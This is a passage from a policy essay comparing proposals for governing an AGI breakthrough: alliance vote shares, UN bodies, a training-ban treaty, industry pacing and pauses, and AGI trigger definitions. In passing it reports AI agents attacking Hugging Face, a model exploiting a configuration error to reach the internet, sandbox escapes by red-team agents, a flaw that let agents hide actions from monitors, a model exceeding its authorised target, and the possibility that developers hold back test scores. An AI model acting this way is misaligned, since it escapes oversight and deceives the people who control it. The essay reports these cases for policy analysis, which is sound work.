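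The lead would also depend on barring members from training a model with more than 10²⁷ calculations outside the project. The alliance could approve exceptions, but only if inspectors could check that the model wouldn't be able to automate much AI research. The limit is a hundred times the level at which developers must notify the European Commission, and about 2,000 times the computation used for Covenant-72B. If decentralised training runs kept growing 20-fold a year, they would reach it in about two and a half years. The alliance could change the limit as algorithms improved.

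Countries outside the alliance that also respected the ban would receive some of the profits, access to certain models, and a promise that members wouldn't use AI to violate their sovereignty. Those that didn't would lose all AI-related trade with members.

### What could the United States pass alone?

Both the summary of the plan and the draft treaty give the United States 52% of the shares, and votes follow shares.

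| Holder | Share |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| The eight other founders together | 15% |
| All countries in good standing, meaning those that respect the ban and don't attack members | 10% |
| Other governments, companies and individuals, who would buy in stages | 23% |

Most decisions need a simple majority, so the United States could pass them even if every other country voted against. Major decisions need two-thirds, or 66.7%, so the United States would need another 14.7 points. The eight other founders have 15 between them, so all nine together would just pass the threshold with 67%. Everyone else has 33%, slightly too little to block them. Even if China bought every share on sale and all the countries in good standing sided with it, the founders could still outvote them if they stayed united.

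The smaller founders have less protection than this suggests. Under the draft treaty, the United States could ignore all eight other founders and get the 14.7 points it needs from other shareholders. The summary, unlike the draft treaty, also requires two-thirds of the founders to agree. The United States would then need five of the other eight, and any four founders could block a decision. That condition would protect Britain or Japan far more than a couple of per cent of the votes would.

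A further gap concerns shares without votes. Companies and individuals may buy shares but can't vote, and the draft doesn't say whether their shares still count towards the total. If they don't, and such investors hold *c*% of all shares, the American share of the vote is

52 ÷ (100 − *c*).

This reaches two-thirds when *c* is 22. If private investors bought 22 of the 23 points on sale, the United States could pass every major decision alone. The same problem could arise on the first day, before anyone had bought those shares, because 52 ÷ 77 is 67.5%. The negotiators could fix this by adding one sentence to the treaty, provided they noticed the problem.

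Outsiders would have even less influence. Only countries with more than 1% of the investment would sit on the board. India has more than a sixth of the world's population, but if every country were in good standing, its free shares would come to roughly 0.9%, which is not enough on their own for a seat.

The major decisions include the choice of developer, limits on the model's goals, when to deploy a model, whether to publish its weights, who may join, how to enforce the rules, and any change to the treaty. The list does not include starting a training run, halting a system or, unless "deploy" covers it, using a model internally. The United States could therefore make those choices alone, subject to a safety policy that would itself need two-thirds of the votes. Control over internal use would by itself give one member a lot of power.

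Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) defends giving other countries a say in only a few decisions, arguing that this makes the project easier for the US government to accept and less likely to be slowed by bureaucracy. Allies would still have some influence, whereas they would have none over a purely American project.

The main danger is that the alliance would create a monopoly and one country would then take it over. Forethought relies more on engineering than on votes to prevent this. Half the computing power would be outside the United States, and the leaders of all the founding countries would have access to switches that could shut down the data centres. If the technology allowed it, each founder would also hold part of the encrypted weights, and two-thirds of them would have to agree before anyone could decrypt the model. These would be real obstacles to an American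 takeover. But of these safeguards, the draft treaty includes only the division of computing power, and a government that planned to leave might copy the weights while they were in use.

The treaty's terms would also be temporary, as Intelsat's were. Members would have to agree on permanent ones within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. Forethought defines AGI as a system that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people, and an expert committee would decide doubtful cases. Choosing that committee isn't on the list of major decisions either, so the United States could probably pick its members and postpone the renegotiation. The 2045 deadline limits the delay, but members could still wait a long time for a fairer vote.

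Washington may not accept even these terms. Forethought suggests that allies could offer money, skilled people and a secure supply of chips, and could threaten to withhold equipment such as the Dutch company ASML's chip-making machines. It thinks the threats needn't be very credible because the allies would be asking for so little, and that governments would take the idea much more seriously if they believed an intelligence explosion was close. Some of the same countries already cooperate through Pax Silica, which Germany and the Netherlands joined in June 2026. However, its declaration isn't binding, and cooperating on supply chains is a much smaller commitment than sharing votes on the release of AGI.

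### The United Nations route

In May 2025 a panel chaired by Glenn submitted a report on AGI to the President of the UN General Assembly. A council of the Assembly's former presidents had commissioned it. The Millennium Project's *High-Level AGI Expert Panel makes recommendations for the United Nations* (2025) lists Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, and Stuart Russell among the panel's members. The panel warned that AGI could arrive within the decade and, in a passage quoted by Mindplex, urged governments to start at once.

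The panel asked for a special session of the Assembly to consider four proposals:

- An observatory would track progress towards AGI and warn governments early.
- A certification system would check that AGI was secure, under control and not deceptive.
- A framework convention would set shared aims and leave the details to flexible protocols.
- A feasibility study would examine whether the UN should have an AGI agency.

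Each of the 193 member states has one vote in the UN General Assembly, so a poor country would have far more formal influence there than as a small shareholder in a company or a minor member of an alliance. But Assembly resolutions can't force a country to stop a training run, and a convention binds only the countries that join it. The proposals therefore still leave open who would hold most of the decision rights.

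Bullock (2025), in *Towards a Global Agency for Governing Artificial General Intelligence*, examines a bolder plan in which a global agency would be the main controller of a single AGI, with support from the UN, the engineering body IEEE, governments and companies. He sees large possible benefits but lists ten challenges, including resistance from companies and the concentration of power in the agency itself.

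The Assembly has created two new bodies since the report, though governments had already agreed to them in 2024 and neither is specifically about AGI. One is a scientific panel, whose 40 members the Assembly appointed on 12 February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The American delegate said her country "will not cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian regimes might influence, but would support cooperation among "like-minded nations" (AP, 2026). Her remarks are slightly more encouraging for an alliance than for the UN.

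In its first report, published in July, the scientific panel found that reliable methods of control were lagging behind what AI systems can do. Its co-chairs, one of whom is Bengio, made no policy recommendations because they thought doing so would politicise the evidence. But in remarks published by the United Nations (2026), Secretary-General António Guterres told governments "Do not wait", saying that the further AI advances without shared rules, the less say they will have in the outcome.

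The panel has paid little attention to AGI itself. In *Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for the former presidents, Glenn quotes Bengio as saying that the panel had no working group on AGI. One group covered AI systems that don't do what people intend, but Bengio said most members were much more worried about present harms, inequality and concentrated power. In the same briefing, dated May 2026, Glenn still suggested that member states request the special session, a year after his own panel had proposed it.

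The other new body, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. All 193 states could take part, together with companies and researchers. Its purpose, as quoted in Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting*, is to discuss cooperation and share good practice. Tanner and colleagues report that it will meet again in New York in May 2027 and has no mandate beyond that meeting. In consultations before the Geneva meeting, governments were the only group to rank building their own AI capacity first, while most of the other groups put safety first. Many states apparently want the UN to help them obtain AI more than they want it to restrain the leading developers.

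In late November, a committee of the Assembly voted 79 to 57, with 42 abstentions, to approve a Russian resolution supporting the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue. Vedomosti's *В Генассамблее ООН приняли резолюцию по ИИ, предложенную Россией* (2026) reports that the resolution stresses the need to keep a handful of companies and states from monopolising AI. It excludes military uses. Brazil, India and China voted in favour, according to 72news.ru's *Комитет ГА ООН одобрил российскую резолюцию об искусственном интеллекте* (2026), and the full Assembly was due to consider the text in December. Both accounts rely heavily on Russian officials, who blamed Western countries for the opposition. The vote is evidence that many governments dislike concentrated control of AI, but they didn't agree on who should have the authority instead.

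The great obstacle to this route is that the United States, the country with the most to restrain, rejects it. The scientific panel estimated that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China another 15%. CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026) reports that in the Security Council in September, the United States opposed global governance of AI, while China called for limits and close cooperation. China is also building its own organisation, the World AI Cooperation Organization, which 29 countries agreed in July to establish. If the United States stayed out of a convention, it would be in much the same position as it is over seabed mining.

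Glenn replies that people once thought nuclear war was inevitable too. In the Club of Rome's *Urgency of creating governance of Artificial General Intelligence*, he argues that shared fear of an uncontrolled arms race led to agreements, and that fear of an AGI race should do the same. It may, but the superpowers negotiated those agreements after both had built the weapons. If AGI governance follows that precedent, the rules might arrive after the breakthrough.

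Control over chip sales could give a UN agency some power to enforce its rules. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes an inspectorate like the one for nuclear energy, backed by an agreement to sell advanced chips only to countries whose regulation it had certified. He notes that many steps in making these chips depend on one to three companies, whereas each controlled type of nuclear equipment has at least six manufacturers. But the United States and its allies control most of those steps, so the agency could enforce its decisions only with their help and would have little power over them. Belfield also expects such institutions to take years or decades to build, and he says his case would be much weaker if developers learned to train frontier models on scattered hardware.

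### The plans side by side

Bostrom's plan is partly decentralised, because AGI Corp could release a system only if its directors wanted to and the host government didn't forbid it. Either could halt the system alone. Forethought's alliance would share decisions about release and goals but leave most other decisions to the United States. The UN would spread authority most widely, but its members would first have to give it authority over AGI. The table also includes the kind of network Goertzel favours.

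| Plan | Timing | Who decides | Means of enforcement | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open global investment | Can start now under existing law, with treaties later | Company directors and the host government | Courts, company law and the host's safety rules | Small shareholders gain income but almost no control |
| Intelsat for AGI | Needs a treaty, money and shared data centres before AGI, with new terms within five years of AGI or by 2045 | The United States alone on most matters, and two-thirds of the votes on major ones | A limit on outside training, loss of AI-related trade, and shutdown switches | One member could dominate a monopoly |
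| United Nations | Needs a special session and a convention, which may take years | Member states with one vote each, but no body yet has authority over AGI | None so far, and chip controls would depend on the countries that make chips | The United States rejects the UN's authority |
| Decentralised network | Must build AGI before a company or state does | Token holders, machine operators and whoever holds the keys | Operators can withhold their part of the system, but nothing binds outsiders | It will probably not be first, and large holders can capture its votes |

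## Could governments and developers buy time, or agree now only on when to decide?

Most of these plans need years of preparation and take the date of the breakthrough as given. Several other proposals would delay the breakthrough, which would lower *q*, the chance that it comes before any rules, in the test *m* < *q* × *h* × *L*. Another would settle only a procedure now and write the rules when a breakthrough is close. That should lower *m*, the damage from rules that fit badly because people wrote them too soon.

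### A ban on superintelligence

In late 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, published its Statement on Superintelligence. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that this "will be done safely and controllably". By July 2026 it had more than 71,000 signatures. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that the organisers' polling found 64% agreement with the demand and 5% support for the status quo.

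The statement doesn't name anyone to judge the consensus or to check that developers comply. It also covers only superintelligence, which the institute describes as AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. A developer could obey such a ban and still make an AGI breakthrough, because thousands of copies of a human-level system might be enough to shift power sharply.

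In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute work out what a ban would require. They think even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify halting development, perhaps for decades. Nobody can tell beforehand which training run will produce a superintelligence, so their draft treaty limits the size of every run, and the limits are very low by current standards.

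| Calculations used in training | What it marks |
|---|---|
| 10²² | The draft treaty requires approval and monitoring above this level |
| 4.8 × 10²³ | Covenant-72B, the model that volunteers trained over the internet |
| 10²⁴ | The draft treaty bans any larger run |
| About 4 × 10²⁴ | DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025 |
| 10²⁵ | Developers must notify the European Commission above this level |
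| 10²⁷ | Forethought's alliance would ban larger runs outside its own project |

Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be kept in a monitored building. A cluster of that size running at half its top speed would take about four years to perform 10²⁴ calculations, so breaking the ban in secret would be slow.

But this protection would wear off if algorithms kept improving threefold a year, the historical rate that Scher and colleagues cite. After four years at that rate, the same 16 chips could match a run of 10²⁴ calculations in about 18 days. The draft therefore also bans research that advances frontier AI, and the ban could later extend to approaches unlike today's.

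The United States and China would monitor each other through their own intelligence services and inspectors from a joint technical body. They would trace chips through supply records, electricity use and inspections on demand. They would also interview AI researchers, since perhaps only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to the banned work. Countries outside the treaty would face export controls and sanctions and, if those failed, other attempts to disrupt their projects.

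A council would govern the treaty, at first with the United States and China as its only members. Both would have to agree to any new policy, and either could veto the technical body's proposals. That just about meets the definition of decentralised governance, since neither state could decide alone. It would also make the ban hard to lift early, but equally hard to tighten. The head of the technical body could lower a limit in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both governments approved it. If algorithms kept improving in secret, an unchanged limit would allow more capable systems every year, so a government that wanted the ban to fail could veto each update.

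Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for this doesn't exist, and they suggest building up to it in stages. They also estimate that a narrower halt would gain little time. If the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but didn't enforce the ban elsewhere, somebody else would probably catch up in a couple of years.

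The draft treaty grew out of the argument in the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) points out that the book argues much more fully for the danger than for a treaty or for enacting one now. Scher and colleagues supply some of the missing argument. Once a dangerous model exists, governments have to control everyone who might run it as well as everyone who might train one. Meanwhile, chips spread and states may build secret data centres. These are good reasons to start registering chips soon, but weaker reasons to stop all large training runs at the same time.

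### Slowing down without stopping

In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta made a much weaker request in an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They want tools for slowing AI development if that ever becomes necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop these tools, which include verification methods that don't exist yet (letter reproduced in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). They don't ask any company to slow down yet.

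The signatories accept that no company can realistically slow down alone, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Altman told reporters that OpenAI helped shape the letter's wording, so it is less of an independent protest than it might appear. In September, the legislators behind three state laws on frontier AI went further and called on the companies to agree on a pacing framework immediately (New York State Assembly, 2026).

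Later that month, Dario Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies should improve their models more slowly. He wrote that AI had begun to speed up AI research, and that the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents showed what a misaligned group of agents might do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group could be capable of taking over the whole internet. He thought earlier calls for a pause had made little sense because the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers, but he believed an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk.

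His plan has three steps:

- Each company gives outside evaluators, such as the research organisation METR, the kind of access its own employees have.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from governments where the law makes cooperation difficult.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Verification depends on the evaluators, who could watch training as it happens. But a company that invites them voluntarily can ask them to leave, just as it can replace an auditor under the White House accord.

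Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published on 30 November, set out principles for a law. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) lists among them a government power to block unsafe models and a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model could help to build its successor. With a 90-day wait, a new generation of models could start helping to build the next at most about four times a year, however fast the models worked, but the wait would not limit how much each generation improved on the last.

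Amodei still considers a complete pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build AI first. Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* asks whether Amodei would support an indefinite pause that included every relevant party. If he wouldn't, fear of China isn't his decisive objection. In Congress, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed banning superintelligence permanently, which goes further than the 2025 statement.

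### What the companies actually paused

OpenAI stopped training its most capable models in September 2026, after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. It covered reinforcement learning, in which a model improves through trial and error, and the company's internal use of its frontier models. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws that let them reach the internet, and OpenAI fixed these before resuming on 1 October.

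OpenAI itself decided the repairs were good enough and announced the restart on 23 October, three weeks afterwards. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that, in an earlier review, METR and another evaluator, Redwood Research, had found several weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had since patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the two evaluators hadn't verified this.

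Anthropic's delay is longer and less complete. The company, which in February dropped its general promise to pause, has postponed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account, says no incident prompted the delay and that Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. Anthropic is using the time to protect the model's weights from theft and improve the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it does what people intend. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* reports that the company has found over 18,000 problems in its internal systems so far.

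Anthropic has also stopped the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. It had released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 earlier in November, according to Actualno, a Bulgarian news site. It now waits 14 days before letting a newly trained frontier model work on future ones, except for safety research. That is far shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei wants the law to require, and would allow up to 26 new models a year to start work on their successors.

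Six METR researchers have had access at Anthropic since mid-October. Mowshowitz credits the company for this but says the researchers don't have all the access an employee has, because the company also wants to protect its trade secrets. They can report what they see, but the decision to resume training in January is Anthropic's.

Competitors didn't stop in the meantime. Google released four versions of Gemini 4 between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker. The same account reports Amodei's view that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so six weeks is a substantial sacrifice. A company couldn't wait much longer without falling well behind, which suggests that voluntary pauses will tend to be short.

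Governments have agreed to less than the companies have. In September the White House took steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed in his sequel. A hotline could stop one government from mistaking an accident for an attack, but it doesn't limit what either country trains. Trump rejected a slowdown that month because "whoever wins AI wins", as Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called Amodei's essay an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance. The accusation had some basis. Amodei also wants to restrict sales of advanced chips to China, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, so he is asking China to cooperate in a slowdown designed to keep it behind.

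### Who gains from a slowdown?

Goertzel objects that a pause works only while AGI depends on data centres that governments can see, and that a pause benefits the people who call for it.

Scher and colleagues largely accept the first point. They say their treaty would fail if somebody succeeded with an approach that needed far fewer chips. But they conclude governments should act while chips are still traceable and restrict research into such approaches. That restriction might cover projects like Goertzel's own Hyperon, so he has a stake in the dispute too. Until someone shows that AGI can run on ordinary hardware, a pause that covers giant data centres would probably stop most of the projects that matter.

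His second point is harder to dismiss. Amodei himself writes that coordinated pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead". Karpf (2026) observes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when its chief executive proposed slowing down. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, complains that the plan would let the biggest companies write the rules and would put no check on the officials who enforce them. Parekh reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading after the November announcement. Share prices move for many reasons, but investors evidently didn't see the delay as a disaster.

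Amodei replies that binding law is needed because nobody should rely on large technology companies to regulate themselves. A self-interested person can also propose a good rule. The objection would matter less if someone other than the leading companies set the pace, as the treaty's council would.

The institute behind the draft treaty doesn't sell models, and its ban would stop the leading companies from training new ones. But the ban would still protect incumbents in one respect, because they could keep running their existing models while no newcomer could legally train one of the same size. Scher and colleagues also accept that governments might abuse the treaty's monitoring powers. They think the alternative is worse, because one to ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence if there were no ban.

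### A convention that waits for a trigger

Forethought's *A Global Convention to Govern the Intelligence Explosion* instead proposes that governments agree now to hold a convention when an intelligence explosion begins, and leave most of the rules until then. An intelligence explosion here means a period in which AI speeds up technological change as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, perhaps within months. Its author published the note as work in progress and doesn't plan to develop it further.

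A panel of leading experts would decide when the explosion had begun, guided but not bound by technical tests, investment figures and economic statistics. The moment should be late enough for politicians to see what is coming and for AI systems to help with the drafting. It should also be early enough that AI can't yet escape human control and no country is so far ahead that others have lost all leverage. For example, foreign governments might still be able to withhold essential equipment or threaten to steal a model's weights.

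The United States would promise to pause frontier AI development for one month once the panel gave the signal, and would host the convention during that month. Other countries could send delegates if they verifiably paused too and avoided aggressive acts such as stealing model weights. Forethought expects the most important participants to be the United States, China and some European countries. The delegates would give their views, but the United States would probably make the final decisions. Forethought considered giving other countries more power but judged it much less politically feasible.

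The convention's agenda would be enormous. Delegates would draft treaties on the further development and spread of AI, new weapons, and rights for digital minds. They would also have to decide who may use the oceans and space for energy, and how to protect democracy once governments no longer need human soldiers or police. Intelsat's founders took about two years to agree on interim terms for satellites. Forethought hopes AI would speed up the work and experts would write most of the drafts beforehand. It would also let the convention run longer if necessary.

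The plan depends on the takeoff being neither very fast nor very slow. If the takeoff took days, it might be over before the delegates met, though a pause that started automatically would help. If it took decades, ordinary politics could handle the issues. The United States would also need a lead of clearly more than a month. Forethought thinks the United States would accept the pause because it would make theft or a pre-emptive attack by a frightened rival less likely.

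### Does postponing the rules solve the problem?

The convention does avoid much of the harm of premature rules. If the panel raised a false alarm, the main loss would be a month of frontier development, and delegates could go home without signing anything. Drafts written in advance would bind nobody, so the convention could discard any that no longer made sense.

In the earlier example, with *L* = 100, *q* = 0.4 and *h* = 0.3, early rules left an expected loss of 70 plus any loss from their poor fit, and waiting left 82. Suppose a planned convention would produce rules in time in half of the cases where the breakthrough would otherwise come first. That cuts *q* to 0.2, so effective rules exist in 24% of cases (0.8 × 0.3) and the expected loss is 76. If the preparations and the pause add a loss of 1, the total is 77. The convention is then better than simply waiting, but it is better than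 early rules only if their poor fit adds a loss of more than 7.

This calculation keeps *h*, the chance that the rules hold, at 0.3, which may be too high. By the time the panel gave its signal, everyone would know which country was ahead, so the delegates would bargain without a veil of ignorance, much as the United States and the Soviet Union did over atomic energy in 1946. Forethought suggests that the United States might honour the treaties voluntarily, or that the treaties could hand further AI development to an international project. The second remedy is much stronger, but it is the concession that the leading country would resist most.

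Some of the dispute would move to the panel. The note doesn't specify who would appoint its members, and the country that has to pause would usually prefer a late signal, while its rivals would prefer an early one. Microsoft and OpenAI had a similar conflict over declaring AGI, and eventually made almost nothing depend on the declaration. A reader who commented on Forethought's note worried that governments might wait for an explosion that never came and neglect dangers that built up gradually. The reader also suggested that some countries might make larger concessions now because they never expect to have to honour them. That would help the negotiations but cause a serious problem once the panel gave its signal.

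The admission rule would also cause problems. Requiring countries to pause frontier development before they get a seat gives China a reason to stop, but most countries have no such development to pause, and the note doesn't make clear whether they would automatically qualify. It gives no seats to citizens' panels or AI companies. Those who attended could speak but could not outvote the United States. The convention would therefore support the claim about timing more than the claim that no single party should decide.

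The pause would also need a more exact definition. OpenAI's September pause covered internal use as well as training, but a convention that relied on AI advice would have to leave some models running. Inspectors would need to distinguish a model used to advise diplomats from one used secretly to improve its successor. Without that check, a leader with a capable system might gain more during the month than the delegates did.

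## What would have to be settled first, and in what order?

Negotiators would probably run out of time if they tried to settle everything about AGI in advance. Before the breakthrough, they should settle the matters that it would make irreversible and those that other decisions depend on. Everything else can wait for a body with authority to decide.

Applying the rule means asking who would fill a clause in the week after a breakthrough if the founders had left it blank. If nobody has agreed who keeps the weights, the developer keeps them, and others may never get another chance to change that. Very little would happen that week if countries had not yet agreed how to divide the income.

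Negotiators would have to apply the rule strictly, because almost any group can claim that its concern is irreversible. Forethought's proposed convention would discuss rights for digital minds and the use of space, and early decisions about either could last for centuries. But agreement on the halt should come first, because a body with the power to halt a system can keep those questions open, and a treaty on digital minds wouldn't give anyone that power.

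The table applies the rule to eight matters, roughly in the order negotiators would need to take them up. Some details of each matter can wait, but none of the eight can be postponed entirely.

| Matter | Main options | Settle before the breakthrough | Leave for later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope of powers | Advice, a veto over some decisions, or running the system | Which decision rights the body shares | Any further powers |
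| Membership | Leading AI states, chip-making states, all states, or companies and citizens too | The founders and the rule for admitting others | Individual applications |
| Trigger | A definition, a test score, computing power, automation of research, or a panel | The indicators, who certifies them and by when | Updates to the tests |
| Custody of weights and computing power | The developer, one state, or several parties with a piece each | Who holds the weights, the keys and the machines | Sites for later data centres |
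| Emergency halt | Engineers, inspectors, a small council or a full vote | Who can order it, for how long, and who can end it | Long-term conditions for using the system |
| Enforcement against non-members | Rewards, loss of trade, or sabotage | Records of chips and a basic offer to outsiders | Particular penalties |
| Amendment and expiry | Simple majority, large majority or unanimity, with or without an end date | Who can refuse a change | Routine technical changes |
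| Income | Voluntary gifts, shares, taxes or a binding promise | The promise to share | The formula for dividing the money |

### Powers and members

Negotiators have to settle the body's powers and membership together, because a government can't decide whether to join until it knows what the body could do to it, and it can't judge those powers without knowing who else will hold them. The easiest way is probably for a few governments to draft a short text and invite others to accept it.

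The text should name the decisions it covers, including internal use, which a word like "deployment" might leave out. But governments may refuse to sign a very broad text, and it would give more power to anyone who captured the body. A reasonable minimum would be a right to inspect and a right to suspend training, internal use, release and the publication of weights.

Whether an AI can be loyal to a single country or person may also belong on that list. Forethought's draft treaty suggests rules to prevent this. If a leader had a far more capable system that was loyal only to them, others might be unable to change its loyalty afterwards. Most other questions about a model's values can wait, as long as people can still retrain it.

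The founding members need to include every developer that could plausibly make the breakthrough first, or at least the governments that can compel those developers. Otherwise the charter might restrain only the runners-up. If the founders leave membership undecided, a state whose company has just made a breakthrough can choose its partners and set the terms for them. A published rule for admission would reduce that advantage.

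### Had AGI arrived in September 2026?

The trigger is harder to settle, as a dispute over OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra showed. OpenAI released the model on 3 September 2026. The company's president, Greg Brockman, spoke of the beginning of "the AGI era" and, according to AGI Society, added, "For me personally, I do think we're there." But in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, he called AGI a "blurry thing" and said people at OpenAI had originally expected a moment that everyone would recognise, but it hadn't turned out that way.

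On 6 September Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, posted that AGI had arrived. He had said much the same in March, when he defined AGI as the ability to create a billion-dollar company. Kahn (2026) pointed out in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’* that the term had no universally accepted definition. According to Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, Huang didn't mention his March definition in September.

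Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of AI companies' claims, replied within hours that Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions". Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* quotes the post. Marcus also asked whether Huang had a financial incentive, since OpenAI had trained Astra on Nvidia's chips.

ARC Prize, the foundation behind the ARC-AGI-3 test, had published the results that many people cited as evidence. It called them a major milestone but said it wasn't claiming Astra was AGI. Its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that the evidence wasn't there yet, TNW (2026) reported. AGI Society then compared Astra's results with tests researchers had proposed over several decades, and concluded that no test of AGI is generally accepted.

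The critics' standards are open to challenge too. Marcus and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, listed ten tasks and agreed that success at eight would be strong evidence of general intelligence. One task is to write a screenplay good enough for an Oscar, which very few people could do. Forrester, a consultancy that thinks AGI has arrived in a barely competent form, accuses critics like Marcus of shifting the definition of AGI towards superintelligence.

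Nothing binding depended on whether Astra counted as AGI, because Microsoft and OpenAI had apparently dropped their AGI clause that April. If a treaty had required a halt as soon as AGI existed, the same people would have been arguing about whether to switch Astra off.

### Five kinds of trigger

A trigger based on a definition would have given different results depending on the wording. The analyst Gil Luria told Roytburg that Astra's status by Huang's standard in March was "a hypothetical", because nobody had yet seen such a company. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, just as efficiently. Another common definition requires the versatility of a well-educated adult, and the economist Basil Halperin told Roytburg that Astra clearly fell short of that.

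Interested parties can game a definition by choosing the wording or the judge. Aguilera Briones suggests asking who wrote the criterion, who gains from the verdict, who certifies it, who can check or appeal it, and who may revise the criterion. Huang, who sells AI chips, wrote his own definition, certified the result himself and offered no appeal. Six months later he declared AGI again without mentioning the definition. This doesn't prove him wrong, but no government should accept a trigger that works this way.

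A definition can also miss the danger, because a system could shift power sharply without being general.

Test scores depend heavily on how the testers run the model, so they are less objective than they seem. On the ARC-AGI-3 test, Astra's score ranged from 17.5% to 99.9%, depending on how much reasoning the testers allowed and on the harness (the software around the model). Astra's best score in the standard harness was 62.7%, but it scored 96.7% in the harness that preserved its reasoning between requests, even with its reasoning setting at "none".

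If a treaty had set the trigger at 90%, OpenAI could have met or avoided it by choosing the harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* says news coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with an earlier OpenAI model's 7.8%, even though the scores came from different harnesses. TNW had made the same mistake. Inspectors could reduce this problem by running the test themselves and counting the highest score under any set-up the developer uses. A developer might still raise a model's score by training it on similar puzzles, or lower the score by holding back the model's performance.

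A developer's own tests are harder to rely on. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test to see whether a model given a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without its production safeguards, and Astra in none. That may be an important improvement, but outsiders would have to trust the company about both the test and the result.

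A test can also miss a breakthrough because it measures too little or because inspectors test the wrong system. ARC Prize says its puzzles have fixed rules and clear goals and don't represent how open-ended the real world is. AGI Society notes that a proposed solution to a famous problem about fluid flow came from an unreleased OpenAI model more capable than Astra. A trigger that applied only to released models would have missed it.

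Computing power is easier to measure in advance, because a developer must reserve the machines before training starts. Inspectors would still need the records. Huang first posted that OpenAI had trained Astra on 300,000 chips, then deleted the post and said 100,000. Inspectors could also infer little about total computation from the number of chips unless they knew how long the chips ran.

Hastings-Woodhouse proposes requiring a report each time "effective compute", which counts better algorithms as well as more hardware, grows by a set multiple. In 2025 she found that OpenAI's safety framework required new tests at every doubling, Anthropic's at every fourfold increase and Google DeepMind's at every sixfold increase. If effective compute grew tenfold a year, they would require tests about every 3.6, 7.2 and 9.3 months, respectively.

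Developers can evade a limit on computing power by splitting a training run into smaller ones or by letting the finished model compute for longer. The limit can also fail without deception if someone finds a much more efficient method.

Measured automation of AI research comes closer to what people fear about a fast takeoff. The obvious measure is the share of the work that AI systems do, but it can be misleading. Suppose AI systems do a share *s* of a project in almost no time, and people do the rest at their usual speed. The whole project then runs

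1 ÷ (1 − *s*)

times as fast. At 50% the project runs twice as fast, at 90% ten times and at 99% a hundred times. Most of the acceleration therefore comes at the very end, and a trigger set at 90% might give little warning.

The developer would also keep most of the records. It could ask an employee to approve each step and call the work human-led, or count many trivial human tasks to lower the AI share. Inspectors would do better to compare how long whole projects take with how long similar ones took in the past, though research projects are rarely similar enough for an exact comparison.

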